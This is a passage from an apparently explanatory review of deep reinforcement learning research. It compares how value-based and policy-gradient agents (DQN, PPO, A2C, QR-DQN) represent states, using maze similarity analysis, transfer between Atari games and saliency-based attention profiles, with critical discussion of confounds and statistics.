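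The algorithms that search for a policy directly lost less performance, relative to their own starting point, than the value-based ones. The comparison is less clear on the other scale, because the value-based agents started from a much higher level. As a hypothetical example, suppose that noise lowers one agent's score from 1,000 to 800 and another's from 5,000 to 2,500, with random play at 0. The first agent has kept 80% of its performance and the second only 50%, but the second still scores about three times as much.

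Skill confounds the result in a more basic way. In Seaquest, an agent that dives and shoots until its air runs out needs very little information from the screen, so it can keep playing that way through heavy noise. An agent that surfaces at the right moment must track its oxygen, and noise can hide the meter. The simpler agent would look more robust because it had never learned to surface for air. Such and colleagues recognised the problem and said that a follow-up would use the copies saved at human-level play. That follow-up does not appear to have been published, and without human-level copies of DQN and Rainbow, it would have had to rely on Ape-X for the value-based family.

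One could also argue that value-based agents should be more sensitive to noise, because in many states their estimates for different actions are nearly equal and a small disturbance can change which is highest. But the choice of action matters least in those states, so the argument doesn't settle the question, and the zoo's data can't settle it either.

Such and colleagues then added noise to the weights instead of the images. They changed only the convolutional layers, which have the same form in every agent. They expected the evolved agents to do best, since ES and the GA perturb weights throughout training and should favour networks that tolerate it. A2C and IMPALA were the most robust relative to their own scores, though the researchers cautioned that there was no "incontrovertible trend". Skill confounds this test as it does the one with noisy images. The scale of the weights may also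 matter, because the same amount of noise changes small weights proportionally more. Later experiments on evolved networks produced different results about how well they tolerate changes to their weights.

### Reuse of the zoo

The zoo's main purpose was to let other researchers do this kind of analysis without training hundreds of agents themselves. They seem to have used it this way less than its makers hoped. Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2022) listed the zoo among related collections in *Atari Agents* but said it was unclear whether its agents were available.

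The collection Bitdefender released is far larger. It has over 25,000 saved networks on 60 games, mostly with three runs for each combination of algorithm and game, and 51 copies from each run for studying how an agent changes during training. The algorithms are DQN, a variant called Munchausen-DQN, and C51, the method Rainbow uses to learn a distribution of returns. All three are value-based, so the collection can't be used to compare families of algorithms. Anyone who wanted to repeat the frame classifier with whole runs held out and the score display covered would probably have to train the policy-gradient and evolved agents again. The collection does include DQN agents from both training protocols, so researchers could use it to measure how much the protocol alone changes an agent's play.

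## A maze learned by a value-based and a policy-gradient agent

The agents in the Atari zoo rarely played equally well, so differences between their networks could have come from differences in skill. Skill is easier to control in a maze, because agents trained with different algorithms can all learn to solve it. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained one network with DQN and another with PPO on the same maze and compared their hidden-layer activity. Both agents learned the best moves. DQN's network responded similarly to positions that are equivalent in the task, while PPO's responded similarly to positions that call for the same move.

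### Two ways for states to be alike

Halvagal and colleagues illustrate task equivalence with a two-by-two grid. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and gets a reward only for reaching the top right cell. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is.

Imagine folding the grid along the diagonal that runs from the bottom left cell to the goal. The bottom right cell lands on the top left one. Both are one step from the goal, but the agent has to go up from the bottom right cell and right from the top left cell. The fold also swaps up with right and down with left. After this swap, every move from one cell matches a move from the other:

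| Move from the bottom right cell | Matching move from the top left cell | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Right | Reaches the goal |
| Left | Down | Goes to the bottom left cell |
| Right | Up | Hits a wall |
| Down | Left | Hits a wall |

The two cells can therefore be treated as one state. The reduced problem has three states: the bottom left cell, the merged pair and the goal. Q-learning on the full grid has to learn 16 values, one for each cell and move. The fold pairs each value with an equal one, so learning eight is enough.

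A map that shrinks an MDP in this way while preserving its rewards and transitions is an *MDP homomorphism*. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, defined it as a map $f$ on the states together with a map $g_s$ on the actions available in each state $s$, such that

$$P'(f(s), g_s(a), f(s')) = \sum_{s'':\, f(s'') = f(s')} P(s, a, s''), \qquad R'(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a)$$

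where $P$ and $R$ are the transition probabilities and rewards of the original problem, and $P'$ and $R'$ those of the smaller one. The sum is the chance of moving from $s$ into a whole group of merged states, and it must equal the chance of the corresponding move in the smaller problem.

Ravindran and Barto proved that merged states have the same optimal value. With one step left, a state's best value depends only on the rewards, which the map preserves. If the values match with $m$ steps left, they also match with $m+1$, because the map preserves the next reward and the chance of reaching each group. They also proved that an optimal policy for the smaller problem can be converted into an optimal policy for the original. On the grid, "go to the goal" in the merged state becomes "up" in the bottom right cell and "right" in the top left cell.

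An older criterion, bisimulation, would not merge these cells. It requires each action to have the same effect in both, but moving up reaches the goal from one cell and hits a wall from the other.

Two states are *policy-symmetric* if they share a best action, regardless of the task's structure. The bottom left and bottom right cells are policy-symmetric if the agent moves up in both, although one is twice as far from the goal. The bottom right and top left cells are task-equivalent but not policy-symmetric. Lecture slides by Josiah Hanna of the University of Wisconsin–Madison include grouping states by best action among the standard ways to simplify an MDP. Other groupings, such as by equal action values, are stricter than this one but looser than bisimulation.

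### The maze and the networks

The maze copies a labyrinth that neuroscientists built to study navigation in mice. To reach the goal, the agent must choose between two branches at each of six junctions. It sees the maze from above, receives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, and has 200 steps per episode. Many positions are task-equivalent. For example, if two dead-end branches of the same shape fork from one junction, which one the agent is in makes no difference to the task.

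The DQN and PPO networks had the same two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 128 units. DQN's network output a value for each action, while PPO's output a policy and a value for the state. Both algorithms used the same learning rate, batch size and optimiser, but PPO trained for 4 million steps and DQN for at most 2 million (10,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each).

The maze has no loops, so there is only one shortest route to the goal from any position. Two agents that have fully solved it must therefore behave the same way and get the same score. This makes the maze a cleaner test of representation than Seaquest, where the agents had different strategies, but it can't show differences in style of play.

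### Representational similarity analysis

Researchers can't match the units of two networks one to one. Neuroscientists have the same problem with the cells of two animals' brains, so they developed *representational similarity analysis* (RSA). RSA measures how similar a network's responses to different states are to one another, then compares that pattern of similarities across networks.

Halvagal and colleagues showed each network a picture of every state in the maze and recorded the activity of each layer as a list of numbers, $z_i$ for state $i$. They subtracted the layer's average activity over all states. Then they computed the cosine similarity of every pair of states:

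$$S_{ij} = \frac{z_i \cdot z_j}{\lVert z_i \rVert\, \lVert z_j \rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two patterns point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite, regardless of how strong the activity is. In a layer of two units, for example, the pattern (2, 1) has a similarity of 1 with (4, 2), 0 with (−1, 2) and −1 with (−2, −1).

The similarities form a table with a row and a column for each state. The researchers averaged its entries separately over task-equivalent pairs, pairs with the same best action, and all pairs as a baseline. They did the same for the networks before training.

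In the trained DQN network, task-equivalent pairs had high similarity and same-action pairs had low similarity. The PPO network showed the reverse. DQN's grouping by task appeared in the fully connected layers and was stronger for positions deeper in the maze, which dominate the overall average because there are more of them. PPO's grouping by action held at every depth and continued into the separate outputs for the policy and the value.

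### Why the learning rules could produce this

The four-cell grid suggests why the two algorithms organise their networks differently. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, a perfect agent would give these outputs:

| Cell | DQN's action values (up, right, down, left) | PPO's action probabilities (up, right, down, left) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.90, 0.90, 0.81, 0.81 | any split between up and right |
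| Bottom right | 1.00, 0.90, 0.90, 0.81 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Top left | 0.90, 1.00, 0.81, 0.90 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |

DQN's outputs for the two task-equivalent cells are the same four numbers in a different order, so they have the same average. PPO's outputs for those cells have nothing in common.

The contrast is sharper in a large maze. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best and worst moves from a position differ in value by only about 2%, while a position 60 steps further from the goal is worth 45% less. DQN's outputs therefore mostly reflect the distance to the goal, whereas PPO's policy output only has to specify the next move. That distance is the same for all task-equivalent positions.

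Halvagal and colleagues found that PPO's value estimates were less accurate than DQN's. They concluded that the policy's training signal had dominated PPO's hidden layers, even though the critic shared them. The equivalence proof by Schulman, Chen and Abbeel may explain why. With the entropy bonus of 0.01 that PPO used in the maze, an actor-critic update matches soft Q-learning only if the critic's error is weighted far more heavily than usual. If the low weight on the critic's error is responsible, raising it should make PPO's network more like DQN's.

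### Could the two groupings be confused?

Some pairs of states are both task-equivalent and policy-symmetric, so a network organised by one criterion might seem to be organised by the other. Halvagal and colleagues counted the pairs to check. Of all pairs of states, 2.4% were task-equivalent and 30% shared a best action. Of the task-equivalent pairs, 62% also shared a best action, but only 5% of the same-action pairs were task-equivalent. For every 10,000 pairs, that works out as follows:

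| | Same best action | Different best action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-equivalent | 149 | 91 | 240 |
| Not task-equivalent | 2,851 | 6,909 | 9,760 |
| Total | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

The overlap between same-action and task-equivalent pairs can't explain why PPO's same-action pairs were so similar. Of the 3,000 same-action pairs, 149 were also task-equivalent. If PPO's network had grouped states by task, with a similarity of 1 for task-equivalent pairs and 0 for all others, the same-action pairs would have had an average similarity of about 0.05.

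The overlap matters more in the other direction, because a network that grouped states purely by action would look as if it had learned the task's symmetry. On the same scale, it would average 0.62 over the task-equivalent pairs and 0.30 over all pairs. DQN's network can't be grouping states this way, because its same-action pairs had low similarity.

By the same calculation, PPO's task-equivalent pairs should have been well above the baseline if its network grouped states by action, but they stayed close to it. Perhaps the network gave similar codes mainly to neighbouring positions in one corridor, which look alike from above and usually need the same move. Task-equivalent positions often lie in different branches. Comparing only pairs equally far apart in the maze would test this, as would averaging over the 91 and the 2,851 pairs separately.

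### Deep SARSA: value-based without a replay buffer

DQN's replay buffer is a confound here, as it was on Seaquest. Halvagal and colleagues addressed it with Deep SARSA(*n*), which learns action values from fresh play. In its simplest form, its target is

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next, whether or not it is the best one.

The researchers trained SARSA on a smaller maze, with four choices instead of six, and retrained DQN and PPO on it. Task-equivalent pairs were more similar than the baseline in the SARSA and DQN networks, but not in PPO's. Same-action pairs showed some extra similarity in all three networks, most clearly in PPO's.

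This is good evidence that DQN's grouping by task doesn't depend on a replay buffer or on taking the maximum over next actions. It's less clear that the learning objective alone is responsible. To help SARSA learn, the researchers added a small reward for moves that brought the agent closer to the goal, and they mention this reward only for SARSA. If calculated in the right way, such a reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it gives the agent direct information about distance to the goal, which task-equivalent positions share. There is also no test of a policy-gradient agent that learns from a replay buffer, such as ACER. If the objective is what matters, its representations should resemble PPO's.

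Halvagal and colleagues also followed DQN and PPO through training. In both networks, the representations of all pairs of states first became more similar, and then only the pairs characteristic of that algorithm stayed similar. Each algorithm's pattern appeared before performance peaked, so continued training after the agent had solved the maze didn't cause it. The timing also makes it less likely that PPO's extra data caused the difference.

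### Symmetry or value

Halvagal and colleagues describe DQN's network as invariant to the task's symmetries, but the network may simply encode value. They acknowledge that in this maze, grouping states by value gives the same structure as grouping them by homomorphism, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two descriptions.

The difference matters when the agent faces a new task. If a network has learned that two branches are interchangeable, that stays true when the reward at the goal doubles, whereas a learned value of 0.7 for two positions becomes wrong. Ravindran and Barto noted that states can have equal optimal values without having related policies, so the two descriptions could be tested in an environment where many positions have the same value but are otherwise different. If DQN gave those positions similar codes too, value would be the better description.

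The researchers describe training one maze network with each algorithm and give no number of seeds, so it's unknown how much two DQN networks would differ from each other. They used only cosine similarity, and noted that other measures might reveal different structure. They didn't study soft actor-critic, model-based methods or evolved agents. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares more algorithms, using identical networks on Atari games: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN (a DQN variant that learns a distribution of returns).

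RSA in this form also assumes that each picture corresponds to exactly one state, so it doesn't apply directly to agents with memory, whose activity depends on what they saw earlier. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Rajan, 2025) studied such agents in an open-ended environment by analysing their behaviour and neural activity together, and found planning-like behaviour in networks that had no explicit model of the world. The maze study would need a similar combined analysis to connect its agents' representations to their styles of play.

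### Cartpole, Pong and a language model

Halvagal and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Cartpole and Pong, which have no known exact reduction. Cartpole has an obvious left-right mirror symmetry and Pong has a top-bottom one, so the researchers treated mirrored states as task-equivalent. For the policy, they grouped states in which the trained agent chose the same action, because the best action was unknown.

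In Cartpole, the researchers compared 500 random states with their mirror images. Both networks grouped states by action, so pairs of states had high similarity when their actions matched and negative similarity when they differed. Mirrored states were more similar than random pairs only in DQN's network. A pole leaning left and a pole leaning right call for opposite pushes, so grouping by action should have made mirrored states less similar than average.

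The Pong result was weaker. DQN agents from a public collection represented mirrored screens only slightly more similarly than random pairs, and same-action screens no more similarly than random pairs. PPO grouped screens by action, but only in its later layers and most strongly at the policy output, where almost any working agent would do so. The researchers suggested that convolutional layers, which process small patches of the image, may be poor at detecting a symmetry of the whole screen.

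They also gave a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a text description of a small maze and asked it to navigate. The model's hidden layers grouped positions by best action in all six description formats. Grouping by task appeared clearly only when the description was a tree drawn in text characters. This experiment compares prompts for a single model, so it can't show how training with PPO or any other algorithm changes a language model's representations.

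### Evidence that value-based networks share less between states

The maze results might suggest that value-based agents generalise better, because their networks recognise that different positions play the same part in the task. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a different measurement. They took a batch of states, updated the network on one of them, and recorded how much its estimates for the others changed. Repeating this for each state gives a matrix

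$$A_{ij} = V_{\theta_i}(x_j) - V_\theta(x_j)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights after an update on state $x_i$. In a lookup table, an update changes only its own entry, so the matrix has full rank. In a network with a single weight, every update changes all the estimates in the same pattern, and the rank is 1. A high rank therefore means that the network treats states separately.

In Atari games with frequent rewards, training raised the rank of DQN's matrix and made it resemble a lookup table's. Networks trained with a policy-gradient loss spread each update over more states.

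Lyle and colleagues traced this to the way value-based methods learn from their own estimates of the next state. They wrote the value function as a sum of patterns over the states, each with a number $\lambda_i$ between −1 and 1. A pattern with $\lambda_i$ near 1 changes little from one state to the next, and one with $\lambda_i$ near −1 reverses at every step. The error in pattern $i$ after training time $t$ shrinks in proportion to

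$$e^{-t(1 - \gamma\lambda_i)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the rate is 0.01 for the smoothest pattern and 1.99 for the most jagged one, about 200 times faster. So early in training, the network mostly learns to tell neighbouring states apart. The derivation is for a lookup table, but experiments suggest the effect persists in deep networks.

The two studies are compatible. Only 2.4% of the pairs in the maze were task-equivalent, so DQN's network could give the states in those pairs similar codes and still keep most other pairs separate. PPO's grouping by action covers 30% of pairs, which would let an update on one state affect many others. Value-based networks may therefore make finer distinctions and group states mainly where the values agree. The maze also gives a value-based network less reason to separate states, because its only reward is at the goal, and Lyle and colleagues found that networks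 trained without rewards continued to share updates widely.

### Moving an agent to a new game

Halvagal and colleagues expected DQN to transfer better than PPO between games with a mirror symmetry. They trained DQN, QR-DQN and PPO on Breakout, Space Invaders or Pong for 10 million steps, gave each network a new output layer, and trained it on another of the three. The table shows the average score over three seeds, late in the 20-million-step runs, without and with the earlier training.

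| Trained first on → then on | DQN | QR-DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong → Breakout | 4.15 → 4.90 | 4.34 → 4.87 | 5.13 → 4.73 |
| Space Invaders → Breakout | 4.15 → 5.45 | 4.34 → 4.73 | 5.13 → 5.06 |
| Breakout → Pong | 11.78 → 12.69 | 13.18 → 13.33 | 2.12 → −1.67 |
| Space Invaders → Pong | 11.78 → 5.89 | 13.18 → 11.79 | 2.12 → −2.05 |
| Breakout → Space Invaders | 19.27 → 19.29 | 21.65 → 22.49 | 15.72 → 15.17 |
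| Pong → Space Invaders | 19.27 → 20.17 | 21.65 → 20.15 | 15.72 → 16.82 |

(For QR-DQN from Breakout to Space Invaders, the published final score doesn't match the published gain of 0.84. The table uses the gain.)

DQN improved in five of the six cases (in one of them by almost nothing), QR-DQN in four, and PPO in one. Most of these changes are small compared with the variation between runs. For example, the larger of DQN's two gains on Space Invaders was 0.9 points, while the standard deviation without earlier training was 2.1. DQN also had the biggest loss in the table, from Space Invaders to Pong.

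The researchers attributed that loss to the direction of the symmetry, which differs between the two games. They noted that DQN gained most from Space Invaders to Breakout, where the symmetry has the same direction. But DQN also improved from Breakout to Pong, from Pong to Breakout, and from Pong to Space Invaders, although the direction changes in all three cases. It gained nothing from Breakout to Space Invaders, where the direction stays the same.

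Skill is again a confound, because the agents' performance was not matched as it was in the maze, where matching made the results convincing. PPO's two large losses were both on Pong, where it had reached only 2.12 points without earlier training, against DQN's 11.78. The advantage was also limited to early training. When the researchers trained the agents on the first game for 200 million steps, with one seed, transfer made little difference or did harm. They suspected that networks lose some of their ability to learn after long training.

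Other experiments on DQN point the other way. Sabatelli and Geurts (2021), in *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, moved two relatives of DQN between ten Atari games each and found that earlier training mostly made no difference or slowed learning. They then tried a simple game called Catch, in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball, and measured

$$r = \frac{\text{area under the curve with earlier training} - \text{area from scratch}}{\text{area from scratch}}$$

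where the curve is the agent's performance over training. One version of the game turned the picture upside down and left everything else the same. If DQN's grasp of symmetry helped it transfer, this would be an ideal case. Moving from the normal version to the upside-down one gave $r = -0.479$, so the agent did about half as well over training as one that started from scratch. None of the 12 transfers between versions of Catch had a positive $r$.

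That failure undermines the inference that a network that treats symmetric positions alike within a task will transfer better between tasks. It doesn't contradict the maze results, because a network can treat two mirrored positions in one game alike and still perform poorly on a mirrored game it wasn't trained on.

Sabatelli and Geurts also tested how well DQN networks transferred to the same game they had trained on, after replacing the output layer. With the hidden layers frozen, the networks relearned the game almost at once. When all the weights could change, they ended up performing worse than networks trained from scratch in all four versions. Sabatelli and Geurts suggested that the random output layer and the trained hidden layers fail to adjust to each other. Halvagal and colleagues replaced the output layer too, so their test partly measures how much that replacement disrupts each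 algorithm. Freezing the hidden layers may not be a general remedy, though. *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?* (2020) reports 111 transfers between three other Atari games. Allowing all the weights to change was generally better in these transfers, and the benefits varied widely.

Sabatelli and Geurts suspected that poor transfer is peculiar to value-based deep RL, because other researchers had reported successes with policy-gradient methods. Halvagal and colleagues propose the reverse. Neither claim has strong support, because Halvagal and colleagues used only three games and three seeds, and Sabatelli and Geurts tested no policy-gradient agents.

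### Rotated screens and the missing causal test

Halvagal and colleagues also rotated the screens in a way that preserves the game's symmetry. DQN's average score stayed about the same, while PPO's changed more, and they linked this to DQN's grouping by task. However, they compared agents trained on normal screens with agents trained on rotated ones, which tests how well each algorithm learns from rotated screens. An agent trained on rotated screens from the start has no earlier representation to carry over, so the result provides little evidence about whether a trained DQN agent would keep playing well if its screen were rotated.

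The researchers said their transfer evidence is only a correlation, because DQN and PPO differ in many ways and any of these could affect transfer. They proposed giving PPO an additional loss that rewards similar codes for task-equivalent states, then checking whether it transfers better. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) describes something close to the first half of that experiment. Its actor-critic algorithms learn a policy and a homomorphism map together, and they outperformed strong baselines at controlling simulated bodies from images. Policy-gradient agents can therefore learn a task's symmetries when the loss requires it. Comparing PPO with and without such a loss on the same transfers, at matched scores on the first game, would show whether the symmetry itself helps.

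## What four algorithms attend to in Atari games

The maze study left open how much the contrast between DQN and PPO would vary between seeds. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, released by Beylier, Selder and colleagues in November 2025 and later revised, covers many more agents. The researchers trained ten agents, each from a different seed, for every combination of four algorithms (A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN) and four Atari games (Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman).

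All the agents had the same three convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 512 units, and only the outputs differed. Beylier and colleagues wanted to know which objects on the screen those outputs depended on, and whether this varied with the algorithm.

### Saliency maps and relevance

A *saliency map* is a heat map laid over an input image, showing how much each pixel matters to a network's output. Gradient methods make one by calculating how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Perturbation methods blur or mask a patch of the image and run the network again to see how the output changes. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it up backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015)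 applied LRP to image classifiers.

The shares have to add up. As Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, put it, the relevances $R_p$ of all the pixels sum to the output $f(x)$. In the Atari networks, a unit $j$ passes its relevance down to the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (a_{i'} w_{i'j})^+}\, R_j$$

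Here $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting it to $j$, and the plus sign means negative contributions count as zero. If a unit with relevance 0.9 receives contributions of 2, 1 and −1 from three units below it, it passes 0.6 to the first, 0.3 to the second and nothing to the third. The final step, from the first layer to the pixels, uses squared weights in place of contributions.

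### The attention profile

A heat map of a single frame is open to interpretation, so Beylier and colleagues labelled the objects in 50 images from each game and added up the relevance inside each object. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, the objects were the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the displayed score. They used the same images for every agent, so differences between agents can't come from the agents having visited different parts of the game.

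For an object $o$ made up of the pixels $P_o$, the profile is

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in P_o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of images and $R_k(x)$ is the relevance of unit $k$ in the last hidden layer. $R_p^{(k)}(x)$ is the relevance that pixel $p$ receives when the calculation starts from unit $k$ alone. $S$ is the smallest set of units that together carry at least 90% of the relevance, and leaving out the rest saves time and reduces noise.

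In a made-up example, three units in a network have relevance 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for one image, and the unit with 0.1 drops out.

| Object | From unit 1 | From unit 2 | Profile | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.33 | 41% |
| Paddle | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.21 | 26% |
| Bricks | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.27 | 33% |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

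The remaining 0.1 from each unit fell on the background, which the profile excludes. Beylier and colleagues call these shares "attention", but the networks have no attention mechanism like those in language models.

Because the profile is a sum over pixels, it gives large objects more weight. A full wall of bricks covers several hundred times as many pixels as the ball, so an agent with 20% of its attention on the bricks has far less relevance on each brick pixel than on each ball pixel. Lapuschkin and colleagues had avoided this by dividing the mean relevance of an object's pixels by the mean for the whole frame. Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in their own version of Pong and found that an untrained A2C network put more attention on it. The profile is therefore a reasonable way to compare two algorithms on the same images, but it doesn't reliably show whether one agent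 depends more on the bricks or the ball.

### Similar beginnings, different endings

Early in Breakout training, attention to the bricks and the score fell quickly in all four algorithms, while attention to the ball and paddle rose. These changes came before the agents' scores improved noticeably. In the other three games, the early changes were also broadly similar across algorithms, with small exceptions such as A2C's stronger attention to the opponent's score in Pong.

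The algorithms diverged later. In Breakout, DQN and QR-DQN gradually shifted their attention back to the bricks, which eventually received about 60% of the total, while the bricks' share stayed near 20% in A2C and PPO. This fits an earlier result from Lapuschkin and colleagues, who followed a DQN-type network through six training runs on Breakout. The network's relevance moved from the ball to the paddle and then to the "tunnel", a gap at the edge of the wall through which a player can send the ball to bounce behind the bricks.

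Differences in skill explain part of the pattern for DQN, which levelled off at about 200 points while the other three algorithms reached about 400. They can't easily explain the result for QR-DQN, which scored about as well as A2C and PPO but put three times as much of its attention on the bricks. Most of the Atari zoo's results lacked this kind of comparison between algorithms with similar scores.

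LRP may exaggerate the contrast, however, because the networks' outputs mean different things. DQN's outputs are expected scores, which in Breakout depend heavily on how many bricks are left. Suppose the values of three moves are 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, where the bricks account for the 5 and the ball's position accounts for the differences. LRP explains the whole output, so it would assign most of the relevance to the bricks, although only the ball affects which move is best. A policy network's outputs don't include an expected score shared by all moves. So, judging from the profile alone, a 60% share could mean that the bricks guide DQN's play or only that they help it predict the score.

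### How clearly the profiles separate the algorithms

To test whether the profiles differed by algorithm in all four games, Beylier and colleagues used analysis of similarities (ANOSIM). The 40 agents trained on one game form 780 pairs. The researchers measured the distance between the two profiles in each pair, and the test ranks these distances from smallest to largest. The manual page vegan's *Analysis of Similarities* gives the statistic as

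$$R = \frac{\bar r_B - \bar r_W}{N(N-1)/4}$$

where $\bar r_B$ is the mean rank of pairs from different algorithms, $\bar r_W$ is the mean rank of pairs from the same algorithm, and $N$ is the number of agents. In this case, 180 pairs share an algorithm and 600 don't. If every one of the 180 were closer together than every one of the 600, the mean ranks would be 90.5 and 480.5. Their difference of 390 equals the divisor, which makes $R = 1$. If the algorithm made no difference, $R$ would be close to 0.

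The results were 0.80 for Pong, 0.88 for Space Invaders, 0.90 for Breakout and 0.93 for Ms. Pacman. So two agents trained with the same algorithm from different seeds nearly always had more similar profiles than two trained with different algorithms.

These values also show that some algorithms had distinct profiles even within a family. If A2C and PPO had indistinguishable profiles, as did DQN and QR-DQN, and the two families were as far apart as possible, the 380 pairs within a family would take the lowest ranks in random order. Then $\bar r_W$ would be about 190.5, $\bar r_B$ about 450.5, and $R$ about 0.67. The observed $R$ was higher than this in all four games.

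The reported significance level says less. It is $p = 0.01$ in every game, and the identical values come from the way the researchers ran the test. scikit-bio's *skbio.stats.distance.anosim*, the implementation they used, shuffles the algorithm labels at random and recalculates $R$ each time. With $w$ shuffles, of which $b$ give an $R$ at least as large as the real one, *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the p-value as

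$$p = \frac{b+1}{w+1}$$

Beylier and colleagues used 99 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/100, and all four games reached it. One of their captions marks the results as $p < 0.01$, which 99 shuffles can't produce. Leaving out the added 1 would have given a p-value of zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) argues that this makes no sense for a test based on a random subset of the possible shuffles. With 9,999 shuffles, the p-value might well have been far smaller.

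According to vegan's documentation, ANOSIM can also fail to distinguish a difference between groups from a difference in how widely each group is spread. That could make a small $R$ significant, but it is unlikely to explain values this high. If the four algorithms had the same average profile and differed only in spread, agents from the most variable algorithm would be further from one another than from agents of the other algorithms, and $R$ would stay low.

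### The case against saliency maps

These results don't show that the attention profile measures anything that affects play. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) made the best-known case for doubting such saliency maps in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to make claims about deep RL agents, 46 claims in all. Forty of the claims tried to explain what the agent was doing, but only three came with any further experimental evidence.

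Some of the claims were impossible to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver in Seaquest but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not think of an observation that would prove this wrong. They recommended that researchers specify which object is salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. A researcher can then change the object and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

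They tried this on three claims of their own about A2C agents, using versions of Atari games in which they could set the positions of objects directly:

- In Breakout, the map lit up around a tunnel in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When the researchers moved the tunnel elsewhere, the saliency didn't reliably follow it. It depended on where on the screen the tunnel was.
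- In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The researchers reset the score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. The agent's play got worse by different amounts, usually because it died early, while the saliency of the score followed almost the same course as before.
- Also in Amidar, enemies close to the player seemed more salient. Measurements over 1,000 frames found almost no relation between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies made no difference either.

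Of these results, the one about the Amidar score is the biggest problem for attention profiles. The score affected the agent's play, as its high saliency suggested, but the size of the saliency did not indicate how much a particular change to the score would harm play. The Breakout result is less of a problem for the earlier finding about tunnels, because Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a DQN-type agent, and A2C may play differently.

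### Recolouring the bricks

Beylier and colleagues cite this critique and designed an experiment to answer it. They changed the colour of the bricks in Breakout and recorded the relative change in each agent's score, repeating the test at different points in training. If DQN and QR-DQN used the bricks only to predict the score, the colour change should hardly harm their play.

The relative change in performance approached −1, a nearly total loss, for DQN and QR-DQN, but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. The researchers also recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which had received little attention from any of the algorithms. Neither change had a measurable effect on any of them, so the value-based agents, DQN and QR-DQN, weren't failing merely because something on the screen looked different.

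| What changed | DQN and QR-DQN | A2C and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the bricks | Nearly all the score lost | Almost no change |
| Colour of the score display | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Colour of the wall | No measurable change | No measurable change |

The claim, in the form that Atrey and colleagues recommended, would be that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to use their appearance and therefore plays badly when it changes. The experiment could have refuted this claim but did not. It was also more specific than the Atari zoo's test with random noise, which covered the whole screen and so could not show which object an agent depended on.

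The result supports a narrower conclusion than "value-based agents are brittle", because the researchers didn't recolour the ball or the paddle. A2C and PPO attend more to these objects and might well have failed if the ball had changed shade. If so, different colour changes would make each family fail, and neither would be more robust overall.

The test also doesn't show what the value-based agents had learned about the bricks. The networks receive grey images, so a new colour appears to them as a change in brightness over a large area. That might shift DQN's action values unevenly and change which action has the highest value. An agent could fail this way even if it had no strategy for the bricks, such as digging a tunnel. Atrey and colleagues call changes like this *distortions*, because they alter the pixels but not the state of the game. Moving a tunnel, as they did, would be a better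 test of strategy. No similar experiment supports the profiles in the other three games.

Beylier and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other kinds of saliency map: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and a perturbation method. They used five agents per algorithm on Breakout and Space Invaders. The profiles again separated by algorithm, and DQN and QR-DQN again put a large share of their attention on the bricks with every method, though the exact shares varied. SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight in A2C and PPO than the other methods did, perhaps because its blurrier maps spread relevance from the ball and the score into the wall.

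This makes it unlikely that the 60% figure is an artefact of LRP. It is a much weaker answer to the broader objection, because several kinds of map can agree and still mislead. Atrey and colleagues used three kinds, and all three were misleading in the same way in Amidar. The brick-colour test is therefore the main evidence against that objection.

### The replay buffer

DQN and QR-DQN differ from A2C and PPO both in what they learn and in where their data come from, so either difference could explain the brick result, as in Seaquest. In the revised version of their study, Beylier and colleagues tested the data explanation by training DQN and QR-DQN on Breakout with replay buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps, with three agents for each size. They measured the agents' scores, their attention to the bricks and the effect of recolouring.

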